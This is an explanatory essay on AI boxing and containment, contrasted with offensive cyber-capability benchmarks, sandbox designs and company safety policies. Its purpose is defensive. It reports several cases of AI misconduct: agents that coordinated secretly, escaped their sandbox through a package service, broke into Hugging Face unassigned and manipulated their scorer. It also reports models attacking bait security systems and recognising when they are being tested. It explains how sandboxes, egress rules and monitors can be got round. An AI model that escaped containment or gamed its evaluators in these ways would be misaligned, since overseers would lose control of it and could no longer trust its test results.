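# Boxing AI systems: containment as a safety strategy, and how it differs from tests of offensive cyber ability

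## What does it mean to box an AI?

AI boxing, or containment, means running an AI system inside an enclosure that limits what it can reach and send out, so that it does little harm even if its goals are bad. In the simplest case, a laboratory has a system whose goals nobody has managed to check, so engineers run it on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. One person, the gatekeeper, types in questions, reads the answers and decides what to do about them. The box consists of the computer, the room and the rules about who may touch what. The gatekeeper could let the system out, or could carry its influence outside by acting on its advice.

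Boxing is attractive because the laboratory does not have to know the AI system's goals, though boxing does nothing to improve them. Checking the goals of a capable AI system is an unsolved problem, while engineers have decades of practice at inspecting cables, permissions and locks. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a layer of conventional software between an AI and the systems it acts on, with a mathematical proof that the layer enforces its safety rules for every action the AI could emit. Such a proof would hold "independent of the AI's capability, training procedure, or strategy".

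### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models learned how to do this from data. What a model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "system" only for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a chat window. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can take a step and use the result to choose the next one. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents.

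A misaligned system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users do not want, though it need not be hostile. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control. According to the paper, a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but an unaligned system might also stay under control with sufficient safety measures. Boxing is one such measure. "Control" is broader than boxing and includes monitoring a system as it works and intervening when something looks wrong.

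Most pessimistic arguments about boxing concern a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. These arguments do not necessarily apply to weaker systems.

The literature mostly treats "boxing" and "containment" as the same thing. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) uses both words for a construct that prevents, detects or otherwise controls what passes between an AI and humans.

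### Three things a box may hold in

That definition doesn't specify what the box should keep inside. There are at least three possibilities: the weights, the running program, and the influence of the program's outputs. People who talk about containment often have only one of these in mind.

A model's weights are a file, and they can get out when a thief, an employee or the AI itself copies them. Uuk and colleagues treat autonomous replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself elsewhere, as separate from the seven other properties they examine, such as strategic deception. They found two studies of it, on models released up to mid-2025, with conflicting results, and they rated the evidence "speculative".

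Company policy documents often use "containment" to mean something close to guarding a model's weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that AI developers publish, equates "containment measures" with security measures. Its scores on that criterion run from 0 to 74 percent. xAI scored zero for stating only that it had "appropriate information security standards", and Naver, a South Korean company, scored zero for describing no such measures. These scores concern whether unauthorized people could obtain a model, and a company could guard its weights very well while still running the model with an open internet connection.

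The tool for containing a running AI program is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, tools and networks the program can reach. Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to "directly affect the external world". The word "directly" matters because a program that cannot reach anything outside its sandbox may still affect the world through a person who reads its output and acts on it.

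Because of that indirect effect, the outputs are a problem of their own. An answer can mislead, and code can do something its reader doesn't expect when somebody runs it on another machine. Files can also leak while the program stays contained. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a flaw in one of its products through which a user's files could end up in an attacker's account. The sandbox had worked as designed, but its rules permitted more than the designers had intended.

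The locked room shows that the three kinds of protection are largely independent. Cutting the network stops the running program from reaching other computers, but it doesn't stop a visitor from walking out with a copy of the weights on a drive, or a gatekeeper from believing a false answer. Encrypting the weights helps against the visitor but doesn't protect the gatekeeper. Requiring two people to agree before anyone acts on the system's advice protects against bad advice but not against theft. Calling an AI "contained" therefore conveys little unless it is clear which of the three the speaker means.

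### Where the idea came from

Concern about the outputs goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Computer scientists had a related worry about ordinary software, which Butler Lampson named the confinement problem in 1973. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler then proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine what the machines produced and use it safely.

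In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining an AI "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argued, there is little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

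If a keeper takes one minute to read a message and reply, a prisoner that thinks a million times faster has nearly two years to prepare the next one. An eight-hour shift lasts about nine hundred years for the prisoner. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster. He thought a mind that was also better in kind would differ from ours far more profoundly, though he admitted it was hard to say how.

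Vinge offered an analogy, not a proof. The prisoner gets out because the masters want advice and follow it, so the objection is about the influence of outputs and would apply however good the locks were. The analogy also seems to overstate the advantage of speed. The prisoner may have two years to think between messages, but learns about the masters only as fast as they send data, and thinking can't replace missing evidence. Masters who ask narrow questions and check each answer independently are in a better position than the ones Vinge imagined. Still, I think most readers would grant that he established a trade-off, in which the more the keepers rely on what comes out of the box, the less the box protects them.

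The AI boxing entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later debate, divides the problem into two tasks. One is to stop the system from interacting with the world, and the other is to stop it from convincing its keeper to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried out the second in 2002, with people playing the AI and the keeper.

### Capability control and motivation selection

The usual classification of boxing among AI safety methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's account of the relevant chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, starts with a familiar problem in economics. Someone who hires an agent to buy a house cannot see how hard the agent looked, and the agent does not have to live there. Bostrom argued that the engineers of an advanced AI face a harder version of this problem, with the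 AI as the agent.

He sorted the remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do. Motivation selection shapes what it aims at, for instance by training it towards goals that people share. Boxing belongs to capability control, along with three other methods:

- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- Stunting makes the system weaker, with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data.
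- Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut the system down if it tries to get out, gains an unexpected ability or shows suspicious changes inside.

Danaher remarks that incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection, which makes sense because a reward works only on a system that values it.

Bostrom divided boxing into physical containment, which removes the system's means of acting on the world, and informational containment, which restricts what information flows in and out. At the extreme, the system could only answer typed questions with "yes" or "no". He expected both kinds to make the system considerably less useful, and he doubted that any system could be perfectly isolated while a person still interacted with it.

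According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the book, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, even if the box never leaks. While one careful group keeps its AI locked up, a less careful group may release another. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. This objection may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes, because a boxed AI might do enough useful work to help its keepers reach a more stable situation.

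Engineers still make this division under other names. Anthropic separates defences in the environment, which limit what an agent can do, from defences in the model, which only influence what it tends to do. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that included sending login credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences relied on the user's intentions, and the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only defences in the environment would have prevented this. A perfectly obedient model would also have failed this test, so a box can be useful against harms unrelated to misalignment.

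### What a container has to do

Bostrom's categories classify boxing but give engineers little guidance on how to build a box. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for a container in which researchers could test an AGI whose motives and abilities are unknown. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system with roughly human breadth of ability. The container must prevent the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and it must keep the researchers' observations of the AGI trustworthy.

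Their example is a system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers, with a high score as its only objective. It explores running and jumping, then the game's bugs, which it treats as just another part of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, and the system could do the same to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. If the software that reports the score can hold a bigger number, the system could get a higher score by reaching the computer that runs the game, which may in turn be connected to a network. The system would leave the game to raise its score, without needing any hostility towards people.

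The example also shows why observations must be trustworthy. A researcher who saw only the score would think that the system had played brilliantly. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the tests used to find out whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

They derived a list of more specific aims from these two. A container should close unintended channels in and out, let researchers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test, and support tripwires that the system can neither remove nor inspect in detail. It should also keep logs out of the system's reach, make every run repeatable, and prevent experiments on the same hardware from communicating. The locked room does poorly against this list. Removing the network closes some channels but doesn't protect the test data or the hardware, so a system in that room could corrupt the record of its behaviour that the gatekeeper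 reads.

Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment measures by how much they hinder the work. A light measure, such as an accessible off-switch, takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. A medium one noticeably slows the work, and a heavy one, such as allowing the system only to answer a few multiple-choice questions, severely limits what the system is good for. In 2016 they judged that researchers needed only light measures for the systems of the day, but that these would probably not suffice for an AGI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself. The container can enforce a rule about who may talk to the system, but people have to choose the rule. Past some level of intelligence, they thought it should forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system.

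### From one mind to many agents

Vinge's prisoner is alone in the house, and the early debate generally pictured one superintelligence in one machine. Developers now run many agents at once and deliberately give them tools, because an agent without access to anything can do very little work. Anthropic reports that it now routinely grants Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Its engineers now focus on how much damage an agent could do with the access it has.

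Containing many agents at once also changes the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that agents in an internal test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had assigned the break-in. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them. Both of the 2016 requirements failed, because the agents tampered with things outside their remit and worked on the measurements people would have used to judge them. A box for many agents therefore needs to separate them from each other as well as from the outside world.

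The gatekeeper has changed the most. In the locked room, one attentive person reads every answer. The gatekeeper for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was originally the user, who had to give permission before each risky step. Users approved roughly 93 percent of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. In response, Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox where it could do most of its work without approval, which cut the number of requests by 84 percent.

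## How do tests of hacking ability use the same words for different things?

Whether a sandbox can contain an AI agent depends partly on how good the agent is at breaking into computers. Developers measure that skill with offensive cyber capability evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. These tests come from computer security, which has its own meanings for "box", "sandbox", "containment" and "escape". A headline that a model "escaped a sandbox" may therefore mean that it completed an assigned task, or that it broke out of the laboratory's own box.

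### A hacking test from start to finish

Many of these tests use the format of capture the flag, a kind of contest that security people also use for training. The organisers set up a computer with a security weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where an ordinary visitor cannot read it. Anyone who submits the right string has shown that they got in.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a task built around a login page with one-time passwords. The agent receives a short instruction to capture the flag at a given network address, together with a copy of the website's code. The agent works in a container, a lightweight sandbox with a command line and common hacking tools. The target machine runs in a separate container that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent's copy of the code contains a dummy flag, and only the target machine holds the real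 one, so the agent has to find the weaknesses in the code, plan an attack and carry it out on the live copy.

At each step, the model writes a command, and the test software runs it and adds the output to the model's memory for the next step. When the agent submits an answer, a program compares it with the key and awards 1 or 0. That score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, so Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details. They rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

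A captured flag proves that the agent got in, but not how. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a specific flaw to use and had a second AI read the record of each successful attempt to check that the agent had used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 passed the check, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 passed. In the remaining cases the agents had found another way in, usually through a flaw close to the assigned one. Sometimes an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the software for a new one.

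### Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering skills such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. In 2024, the best models, working without hints, solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have since solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic runs, according to hugobowne's results page *Cybench*. Anthropic now considers the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models, according to the newsletter kenhuangus. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions, and it came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93 percent of the human participants.

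*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw, rather than find a flag. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and leaves the fixed one running, which shows that the agent triggered the right flaw. Human experts need about five hours for this kind of work. The best score in the original experiments was 22 percent, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Scores had risen by June 2026, when Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reported 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for authorised security work, and 83.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E*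 (2026), also covers finding and repairing flaws, which are skills that defenders need.

Crashing a program falls well short of controlling it, and ExploitGym tests whether an agent can get from one to the other. Its original version had 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs the agent's own code on the target machine and retrieves the flag. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13 percent. The current version has 869 tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gave its score as 42.4 percent.

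These percentages are only loosely comparable. Machine Heart reports that GPT-5.5 scored almost 26 percent on ExploitGym, about double what Wang and colleagues measured. Test conditions also vary. In its runs with Astra, OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce but set no time limit. Claude Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks when given six hours instead of two, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about half an hour.

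Scores are even harder to compare across benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task it attempted but only 15 of the 898 in ExploitGym. Once most models score near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes to this some of the early confusion about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Evaluators have responded by making the tests harder. The UK's AI Security Institute, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, started in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and now simulates attacks with many steps.

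### Why testers switch off the safeguards

Companies usually sell their models with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments without these filters, through programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic lift them for approved security researchers. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any attack. In 88 percent of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. A score of zero under these conditions shows the effect of the filters, but anyone who bypassed them or stole the weights could still use the model's full ability.

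Another reason to test a model without safeguards is that some customers are allowed to use it that way. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off partly because approved security professionals would use that version.

Training still affects a model's behavior after the filters are removed. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, declined 23. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, compared with 15 for its predecessor, and often gave up early after judging that a flaw was unusable. A low score can therefore result from refusals or giving up early, as well as from lack of skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, treats evaluation results as a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting or more time.

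### How the scores affect a release

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

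Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Its experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised without giving it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

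OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the rating led the company to delay parts of the model's development and release, train it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and at first allow only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work. The company also distinguished the risk that a malicious person might use Astra for an attack from the risk that Astra might itself do something nobody had authorised. Refusals and filters mainly defend against the first risk, and boxing mainly defends against the second.

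Anthropic's policy has two levels. A model at the lower level gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still needs people to run a large operation. A model at the upper level can conduct operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at the lower level, though getting closer to the upper, and released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and passes most blocked hacking requests to a weaker model, so the public gets roughly that model's hacking ability. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is available to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this arrangement for the next version. A higher hacking score can therefore change who gets which version of a model without stopping its release.

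None of these scores gives the probability of a real attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the main benchmarks, treats them as complementary kinds of evidence with no common scale. How often attacks happen also depends on who has access to the models, what those people want and how well their targets defend themselves.

### The shared words

| Word | In AI boxing | In security work |
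|---|---|---|
| Box | The enclosure around an AI system | A computer that someone is trying to break into (here called the target machine) |
| Sandbox | The isolated environment in which an AI system runs | An isolated environment for any untrusted program, including one built into the software under attack |
| Containment | Limiting what an AI system can reach and send out | A stage of responding to an intrusion, when defenders stop the intruder from spreading |
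| Escape | An AI system's reaching something that its box should deny it | A class of software flaw that lets a program out of its sandbox, or an attack that uses such a flaw |

The word "box" has nearly opposite meanings in hacking tests and AI boxing. Some of Cybench's tasks come from a competition run by Hack The Box, a company in whose name "box" means a machine to break into. A model attacking that kind of box starts outside and tries to get in, whereas in AI boxing the model starts inside and the worry is that it will get out.

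"Sandbox" is harder because both meanings can apply to a single experiment. In ExploitGym, the agent works in one sandbox, an isolated environment that the evaluators set up for their own protection. In the Linux tasks, the target machine has a second sandbox, which the agent must break out of to reach the flag. The instructions cover the second sandbox and give no permission to attack the first. The newer version of the benchmark keeps the agent's environment offline throughout, which OpenAI describes as a way to discourage cheating and leave fewer openings for an unassigned escape from the first sandbox.

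The word "escape" is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI reported that Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox. Browsers have sandboxes to protect users from malicious web pages, and OpenAI's experts had asked Astra to defeat this one in a laboratory. The result did not involve the box around Astra. Other tests do concern an agent's own surroundings. For example, SandboxEscapeBench assigns agents the task of breaking out, and Siren examines whether models do it unasked.

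News reports add to the confusion. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of event: agents exploiting a flaw in their test environment, evaluators leaving internet access open by mistake, coding tools running an agent's output outside its sandbox, and a controlled study. In the coding-tool cases, the agent itself never left the sandbox.

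For people who respond to break-ins, containment comes after detecting an intruder and before removing the intruder and repairing the damage. It might mean disconnecting an infected computer or blocking a stolen account. Anthropic uses the word this way when it lists "incident response, containment" among the defensive jobs that its filters should allow, in which a model would help to confine an intruder. But Anthropic's engineering account of how it contains Claude describes sandboxes and permissions that confine the model itself.

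"Containment" has a third meaning in debates about technology policy. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar use it for society's ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. They apply it to synthetic biology as well as AI, and propose measures including audits, control over scarce components such as advanced chips, and international treaties. Containment in this sense could fail even if every laboratory had a perfect box, because the knowledge needed to build the technology might spread anyway. Someone who argues that AI can't be contained may be making this claim about the spread of technology, which needs different evidence from a claim about whether one system can escape its enclosure.

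### Differences in kind

Containment and hacking tests also differ in purpose. A box is meant to protect people and computers outside it from the AI, so its builder wants to know whether it would prevent harm if the AI had bad goals. Someone who runs a hacking test wants to know what the model could achieve if it tried, usually because another person might ask it to. The test protects people only indirectly, by informing decisions that protect potential victims of misuse. The target machine usually holds nothing of value except the flag.

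"Success" also has different meanings. In a hacking test it is an event that evaluators can count, whereas a box succeeds when nothing gets out, which is much harder to establish by testing. If a box holds in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar sessions a day would see about 30 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the AI can tell them apart.

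In a hacking test, the model is told to attack, and a model that declines scores zero on that task. In a box, an unrequested attack is a warning sign even if it fails. So breaking through the same protection could earn a point in one setting and count as a serious incident in the other. Both can happen in one run, as when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into Hugging Face.

On most benchmarks a higher score means a better product, but Wang and colleagues caution that a higher ExploitGym score reflects greater ability or risk and doesn't mean the model is better or safer overall. Blocking a high share of escape attempts reflects well on the box, but the attempts themselves may be a worrying sign about the model.

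### An example: a model that solves 90 percent

Suppose evaluators switch off a new model's filters, tell it to attack, and give it one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 90.

The score is relevant to misuse, since someone with unfiltered access could probably get working attacks on targets like those in the test. How alarming this is depends on the targets. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89 percent on Cybench, but the slightly stronger Opus 4.6 scored less than 2 percent on ExploitGym. Claude Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 98 percent of its attempts on one version of the Firefox browser's code engine, but that test left out the browser's own sandbox and several other defences. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues had the agents retry the tasks where their attacks had worked, this time with standard protections switched on. Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to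 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

The 90 percent score could also understate the danger, because attackers can retry, choose the weakest of many targets, and do so at little cost. GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym attacks cost an average of $23 each. A company that saw this score would therefore have reason to test its filters carefully and restrict the unfiltered version, especially if the tasks used recent flaws and realistic defences.

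Given this score, a developer should assume that the model can exploit weaknesses about as hard as the test tasks, so the box must not depend on such weaknesses going unnoticed. Suppose a box has three layers, each with a flaw as hard to exploit as a typical task, and the model's chances at each layer are independent. A model that solves 90 percent of the tasks would get through all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, while one that solves 10 percent would get through one time in a thousand. Extra layers therefore work very well against a weak hacker but are a poor defence against a strong one, unless they are considerably harder to break than the test tasks.

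Real layers can be harder or easier to defeat than those in this picture. A test task often comes with a description of a known flaw, while a well-maintained layer may have no flaw that the model can find. But a model that defeats one layer may be able to defeat similar layers in the same way, so the chances are not independent. Testing the model on the kinds of parts that boxes use is more informative. OpenAI did this with Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges involving software similar to what it uses internally, including programs that control what data may leave an isolated environment. Astra succeeded on 10, compared with 1 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's security also relies on further layers around these parts, but the result helps engineers decide which parts to strengthen. Hacking scores don't measure whether the model could persuade a gatekeeper to help it.

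The 90 percent score doesn't show whether the model would try to leave. The evaluators told it to attack, and the test included no situation in which it could choose whether to attack unasked. The probability of an escape is the probability that the model tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries, and a hacking score is evidence only about the second factor. A model that tries in one session out of 10,000 and succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts would escape about nine times in 100,000 sessions. A model that tries in half of its sessions and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would escape about five times in 100,000. The two escape rates are similar even though the first model is a far better hacker, because the second tries far more often.

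Measurements of the two factors have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI baited the hardest ExploitGym tasks with surrounding security systems that a model might attack instead of doing the assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's model, which became better at finding flaws and less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests.

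A model that is better at hacking is not necessarily safer. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and it later added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

The records of a hacking test can contain evidence about a model's tendencies even though the score does not. When ExploitGym agents gave up on the assigned flaw and looked for another, they were still attacking the target machine, so this was not an escape. But the switch shows how they behave when the permitted route to a goal seems closed, which an evaluator can learn only by reading the records.

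## What is an AI box made of today?

An AI box today is mostly ordinary security software around the computer that runs an agent's commands. Suppose a company asks a programming agent to fix a bug in its online shop. The agent has to read the shop's code, install a missing software package, and run the program to check the fix. The model usually runs on separate servers with specialised chips, while its commands run on an ordinary computer. Engineers mainly isolate the ordinary computer, and they can do so to varying degrees.

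### From permissions to an air gap

The lightest enclosure uses the operating system's permissions. A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block any of these actions. The rules might let the repair agent read files but change only those in the shop's folder, and block all network connections. The agent still shares a kernel and a disk with everything else on the machine, including any private files the rules let it read. But it starts at once, runs at nearly full speed and can use the tools the developer has already installed. Before any risky code runs, engineers can also add a filter such as Linux's seccomp to block the kernel functions a program doesn't need.

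A container gives a program its own view of the computer, with separate files, network settings and list of running programs. The repair agent would see the shop's code but not the developer's email. But all the containers on a computer (the host) share its kernel, so a fault in that kernel can affect every one of them. Containers start quickly and slow programs down very little. Engineers can also delete one and create an identical copy, which is convenient for running thousands of tests.

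A hardened container reduces a program's contact with the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, for example, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute handles most requests itself and passes only a restricted set to the host. This makes each request slower, so a job that opens thousands of small files slows down more than one that mostly calculates. Some programs also fail because the substitute lacks a function they need.

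A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines, and code that took over one machine's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The virtual machines share the processor, the memory chips and any folder the owner connects to them. Each one has to start an operating system and reserve memory for it.

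Isolation also makes activity inside the box harder to monitor. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, their security teams asked why the monitoring software on their computers couldn't track what happened in its virtual machine. Anthropic explained that the isolation around Claude also kept that software out. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

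Separate hardware removes the shared processor and memory, though the machine may still share a network, a building and administrators. The owner pays for a whole computer even when the agent is idle, and somebody must restore the machine to a clean state after each run. An air gap also removes the network connection, so data moves mainly when a person carries it. The repair agent would have to wait for someone to bring the missing package on a drive. The model and its expensive chips would also have to be inside the gap, because the agent could no longer contact a data centre.

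This order reflects how much each arrangement shares with the outside. There is little direct evidence of how much safer each step is. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation and permission designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on the same benchmark. Configuration can matter more than the type of enclosure. For example, a virtual machine connected to the user's whole disk protects the user's files less well than a container with access to one folder.

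The overhead of containment may also fall. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves and restores its state within milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Rashidi also describes IsolateGPT, which separates the components of an agent system and adds less than 30 percent overhead on most of the queries its developers tested.

### Whatever the agent can reach is part of the box

The repair agent needs its package, so the box must have at least one opening. Egress rules determine what may leave, and the safest ones allow only traffic to a short list of approved destinations. A proxy, a server through which all traffic must pass, can enforce that list and inspect each request.

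The flaw that could send a user's files to an attacker's account involved an approved destination. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on its list of approved destinations as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a site is permission to use everything the site offers, including uploads. The company fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying the credential issued for that session, so it checks whose account the traffic belongs to as well as where it is going.

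Software packages raise a similar problem. Programmers build much of their software from packages in public online collections, and an agent without them can do little. A company can supply packages without connecting the agent directly to the internet by running an internal service that downloads them and passes them on. But the service itself is connected to the internet, so keeping the agent off the internet depends on the service doing nothing except delivering packages. A fault in the service can therefore matter as much as a fault in the sandbox, even if the service's developers never meant it to be a security barrier.

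In July 2026, OpenAI agents without direct internet access got out through such a service before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud", so they were towards the stronger end of the range, and a stronger sandbox alone would probably not have helped.

The same reasoning applies to a shared database, a log server or the software that processes the agent's answers. To find the real boundary, engineers have to list everything the agent can contact, then everything those things can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. They can shorten the list by giving each run its own copy of a service, or by stocking the service with approved packages in advance so that it needs no outside connection. If they also make the service read-only, agents can't use it to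 leave messages for each other. These measures are inconvenient, since the repair agent can't get a package that nobody thought to include.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, also extend what an agent can reach. The simplest defence is to keep them out of the box, so that neither the user, the model nor an attacker can cause them to leak from it. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's protected store. The virtual machine gets a substitute that has fewer rights, works for one session and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

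Some tasks require credentials inside the box, and it helps if these expire soon. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, recommends short-lived credentials in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), its guidance for organisations that test the hacking ability of AI agents. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that goes further by withdrawing each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

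The remaining parts of the box deal with failures of the enclosure. Logs keep a record for later and should be stored where the agent can't edit them. Monitoring examines activity as it happens and raises an alarm. Shutdown limits the damage after an alarm, if it also stops anything the agent has started elsewhere. The Directorate advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown in advance and cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

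### How Anthropic matches the box to the user

Outsiders often can't tell how good a commercial sandbox is. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, complained that sandboxing products rarely come with enough documentation for people to judge how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's account of its own methods as an exception.

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of three products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude can't reach the files on the user's computer, which limits both the harm it could do and its usefulness. Anthropic's main concern here is to protect its own systems, and customers from one another.

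Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, within operating-system permissions. It can read files and write in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic thought it could rely partly on users' approval here because programmers can usually understand the commands they approve.

A newer automatic mode hands many of these approvals to a second model. That model blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, leaving only the sandbox to limit any damage.

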